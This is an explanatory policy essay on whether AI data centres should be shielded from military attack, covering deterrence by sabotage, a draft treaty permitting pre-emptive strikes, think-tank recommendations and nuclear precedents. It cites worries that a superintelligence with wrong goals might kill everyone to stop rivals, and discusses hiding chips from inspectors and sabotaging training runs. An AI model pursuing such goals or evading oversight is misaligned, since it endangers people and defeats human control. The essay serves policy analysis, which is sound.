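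Campaigners for a norm against attacking AI data centres could not count on much public goodwill towards the buildings. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, far more than opposed a nuclear power plant (Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026)). However, the survey was about construction rather than war.

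A general stigma against striking data centres is therefore unlikely in the next few years. A stigma is more plausible against strikes that foreseeably cut off hospitals or missile warnings, because the victims would be identifiable and attacks on hospitals already carry some shame. This narrower stigma would do little to protect frontier training clusters, since nobody dies when a training run stops. Their protection would have to come from fear of retaliation or an explicit agreement.

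## Whether AI facilities should be protected from attack

Whether governments should want an agreement to protect AI facilities depends largely on what they think those facilities will produce. Governments have little reason to leave a training cluster open to attack if it makes a useful commercial product. But if it might make a system that nobody can control, some governments will want to keep a way of stopping it by force.

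### What protection would achieve

The simplest argument for protecting AI facilities is that they provide services civilians depend on. This applies better to ordinary cloud data centres than to training clusters, but it would apply to them too if hospitals and emergency services came to rely on models running on the same chips.

A pact might also make governments less afraid of a surprise attack on their clusters, and so less tempted to attack first. Suppose a government expects to lose 80 per cent of its computing power in an exchange of strikes if its rival attacks first, but 50 per cent if it attacks first itself. If it waits, its expected loss is 80 per cent multiplied by the chance that the rival attacks. On this crude calculation, attacking first would lose it less than waiting if it put that chance above 50 ÷ 80, or about 63 per cent. A credible pact would lower its estimate of the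 chance. Sturdier facilities would raise the threshold, to about 83 per cent if they cut the loss from a surprise attack to 60 per cent and changed nothing else.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. They draw this idea from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

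The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and very large AI campuses. A radar crew can't tell whether a missile heading for a Chinese data centre carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a strike meant only to stop a training run could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

Protection would also let inspectors work safely. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in June 2025 because of the bombing, and lost track of the uranium it most wanted to monitor. Without protection, inspectors at AI sites would face the same danger, and the host might suspect them of collecting targeting data, as Iran suspected the IAEA's cameras of doing.

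### What immunity would shelter

Unconditional immunity for every AI facility would protect the ones that armies use. It would also remove the risk of attack that now gives companies a reason to keep military work out of commercial buildings. Defense.info argues that housing military and commercial work together has become a liability since the Gulf strikes.

Other opponents of immunity think the training itself is the danger. Scher and colleagues point out that developers produce models by automated training rather than writing them line by line, so nobody can reliably give a model particular goals. They think a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of something else. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if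 AI ever outperforms people at every task, though most thought it less likely.

If the pessimists are right, a promise never to attack would protect the most reckless project in the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need some way to restrain countries that had never agreed to it.

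### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal that relies on the threat of attack is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. A threatened state could secretly spoil the rival's training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres or power supply. They argue that if every government expects this response, none will bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already roughly describes relations between the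 leading AI powers.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Nuclear retaliation can come after the attack it punishes, but sabotage has to work before the rival's project succeeds. A state that waits for better evidence may lose its chance, so it has a reason to act early.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to build AI facilities far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. The distance would spare civilians, but it would also make threats to bomb the facilities more credible.

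Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with Frelinger and Mueller about whether AI projects should be easy to disable. Both positions have Cold War precedents. The superpowers hardened and hid their missiles so that neither could win by striking first, while a 1972 treaty limited missile defences and so kept their cities exposed. Frelinger and Mueller would protect AI facilities more as the superpowers protected their missiles, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would leave them exposed, more like the cities. Resilience seems safer if the main danger is a war that starts from fear of a first strike, but vulnerability seems better if the main danger is one country finishing a superintelligence.

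### The draft treaty's "Protective Actions"

The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban superintelligence and let its members use force to uphold the ban. Article XII cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and says it "may require pre-emptive actions". A member could act on "credible evidence" that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or was about to. Its options would include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

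The draft allows force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publicly name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate. A 15-seat council reviews each attack afterwards and can call for sanctions on a member that attacked without good reason.

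The attacker therefore judges the evidence first. Israel did the same at Osirak, also citing self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Members of the new treaty could at least argue that they had consented to such attacks in advance. Countries outside it would not have consented, and the UN Charter states that its obligations override those in any other treaty. The draft also leaves countries open to attack after they withdraw.

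### What CNAS recommends

The executive summary of *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out at what point and how it might act against a Chinese AGI project. This is narrower than the headlines the paper attracted about bombing China. The paper also recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing.

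TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the CNAS report's discussion of the options, in which sabotage by infiltrators or hackers might avoid large-scale retaliation, while missiles and bombs are the "final option" and the most dangerous. The headline presents the last option as a recommendation. Still, CNAS is asking officials to consider when to intervene, whereas planners don't consider an attack that carries a stigma.

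Some of the report's own findings weaken the case for a strike. CNAS thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. It also doubts that AGI is yet the central goal of China's AI developers. If both judgments are right, a preventive attack could start a war over a smaller threat than the attacker imagined.

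*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likened talk of such strikes to terrorism. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but the warning is sound, because China could use the same label to justify attacking American sites.

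### Escalation

The United States considered a similar attack in 1963 and 1964, when China was close to testing its first nuclear weapon. President Kennedy's officials studied ways to destroy the Chinese programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested a bomb the following month. Such an attack would be much riskier today because China can now hit American cities with nuclear weapons, which it could not do then.

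Supporters of deterrence reply that states would rarely have to carry out a believable threat, and that cyber sabotage is less provocative than bombing. Those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can add that even a nuclear war would be the lesser disaster. Suppose a strike has a 20 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, an expected loss of 100 million lives, but halves the chance that a project kills all 8 billion people. The strike then prevents more expected deaths than it causes only if the project's original chance of killing everyone was above 2.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the two camps fail to engage with each other's arguments, since the answer depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. In an earlier commentary, CNAS (2025) urged humility about military pre-emption for much the same reason.

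### Finding the project in time

*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. AGI needs chips, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world. Satellites can find the largest campuses but can't show what the chips are computing. Delaney notes that there is no single point at which a system becomes superintelligent, so even a government with a spy inside might not know when to act.

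CNAS would have the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models. The draft treaty goes further and would require a full register of large chip clusters every 90 days, as well as protection for whistleblowers. A cluster counts as large if its linked chips are together more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, the draft's upper limit. A developer who wanted to finish such a run sooner would need more chips and would have to either declare or hide them.

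The 140 or so H100s needed to finish the run in seven months would fit in a few server racks, so they might not be hard to hide. An attacker would have to find them through informants or purchase records, and might bomb the wrong building. Deterring a bid for dominance is easier in this respect, because a frontier project needs far more chips.

The victim may have trouble identifying its attacker, too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China stirred up American anger about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond usefully. Deterrence works less well if a saboteur expects to stay hidden, and a government could retaliate against the wrong country.

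### How much time a strike would buy

The world's stock of AI chips has recently more than doubled each year, by common estimates. A country whose stock grows 2.3-fold in a year adds 1.3 times its starting total. If it lost nine-tenths of its chips, it could return to its old total in about nine months, provided that deliveries continued and it still had buildings and power for the new chips. Attacking chip factories and power plants as well could cause a much longer delay, but it would look much more like general war.

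A finished model is even harder to destroy, because it is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and can be sent abroad over a fast connection in under half an hour. An attacker would therefore want to strike before training ended, much as Israel's leaders wanted to strike Osirak before its fuel was loaded.

Supporters of strikes can fairly argue that a delay of a year or two is worth having if governments use it to negotiate or to make AI safer. But Iraq used the years after the Osirak strike to build a larger and better hidden programme. A bombed AI developer would have the same incentive to spread its chips among small sites and keep inspectors out.

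### Conditional protection and the nuclear record

Governments could also protect only some sites, or forbid only some kinds of attack. The table shows how three such rules would have applied to past attacks on nuclear sites.

| Attack | Inspected sites are protected | Strikes need authorisation | Physical attacks are banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
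| Iraq's reactors, 1991 | Violation | Arguably allowed, in a war the Security Council had authorised | Violation |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Allowed, because Syria had hidden the site | Violation | Violation |
| Stuxnet, from 2008 | Violation | Violation | Allowed, if the ban depends on the means used |
| Iran's enrichment plants, 2025 | Disputed, because the IAEA's Board had just found Iran in breach | Violation | Violation |

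Inspected sites were still attacked when a powerful state judged that the condition for protection had not been met. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak because it disbelieved the inspectors. In 2025 it attacked Iran the day after the IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance, which did not authorise an attack. For a while, inspection did make an attack more politically damaging. The raid on Osirak brought unanimous condemnation, while the one on Al Kibar, which was not under inspection, brought almost none. By 2025 that difference had largely disappeared.

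An AI inspectorate could run into the same trouble. If an adverse report might lead to an airstrike the next day, inspectors would hesitate to write one and hosts would hesitate to let them in. Under the draft treaty, when inspectors can't tell what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and the inspectors check that they stay off. That is a better first response than an attack, and members could add a promise never to attack a site while its chips are off. They would still have to decide what to do if a host refused to switch off its chips, as Iran refused to stop enriching uranium when the Security Council ordered it to in 2006.

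A ban on unilateral strikes would take the decision away from the attacker. The draft treaty could do this by having its council vote before an attack instead of after it. There would usually be time for a vote, because large training runs last weeks or months and the draft gives inspectors access to a suspect site within 24 hours. But the draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats without a veto, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other countries decide whether someone may bomb its facilities. If they insisted on vetoes, the council could in practice approve strikes only against weaker countries. The nuclear record is also discouraging, because only the 1991 raids, of the attacks in the table, had any claim to the Security Council's authority.

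Both rules also need a new inspectorate or council. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. CNAS notes, however, that the two countries' leaders had told officials in May to set up a channel for talks on AI.

A ban on physical attack alone could start sooner. It would need no inspectors, a missile strike is hard to deny, and governments could still use the covert methods that CNAS ranks ahead of bombing. But it would leave the easier attacks legal. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that pipelines and water plants were always open to physical attack, but the barriers were high, and networks have made civilians more vulnerable. Tampering with a training run could also produce a model more dangerous than the one the saboteur feared. The drafters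 would also have to decide whether code that wrecks cooling equipment counts as a physical attack, since Stuxnet was only code but apparently broke centrifuges.

After years of sabotage in Iran, Israel and the United States openly bombed its enrichment plants when they decided that other methods were no longer enough. A ban on physical attack would have come under pressure then. Iran could not threaten them with comparable damage, but the United States and China can threaten each other, as India and Pakistan can. A ban on physical attack therefore has a better chance between the United States and China than either of the other rules. It would offer much less to a country like the UAE, which hosts valuable data centres but cannot retaliate in a similar way.
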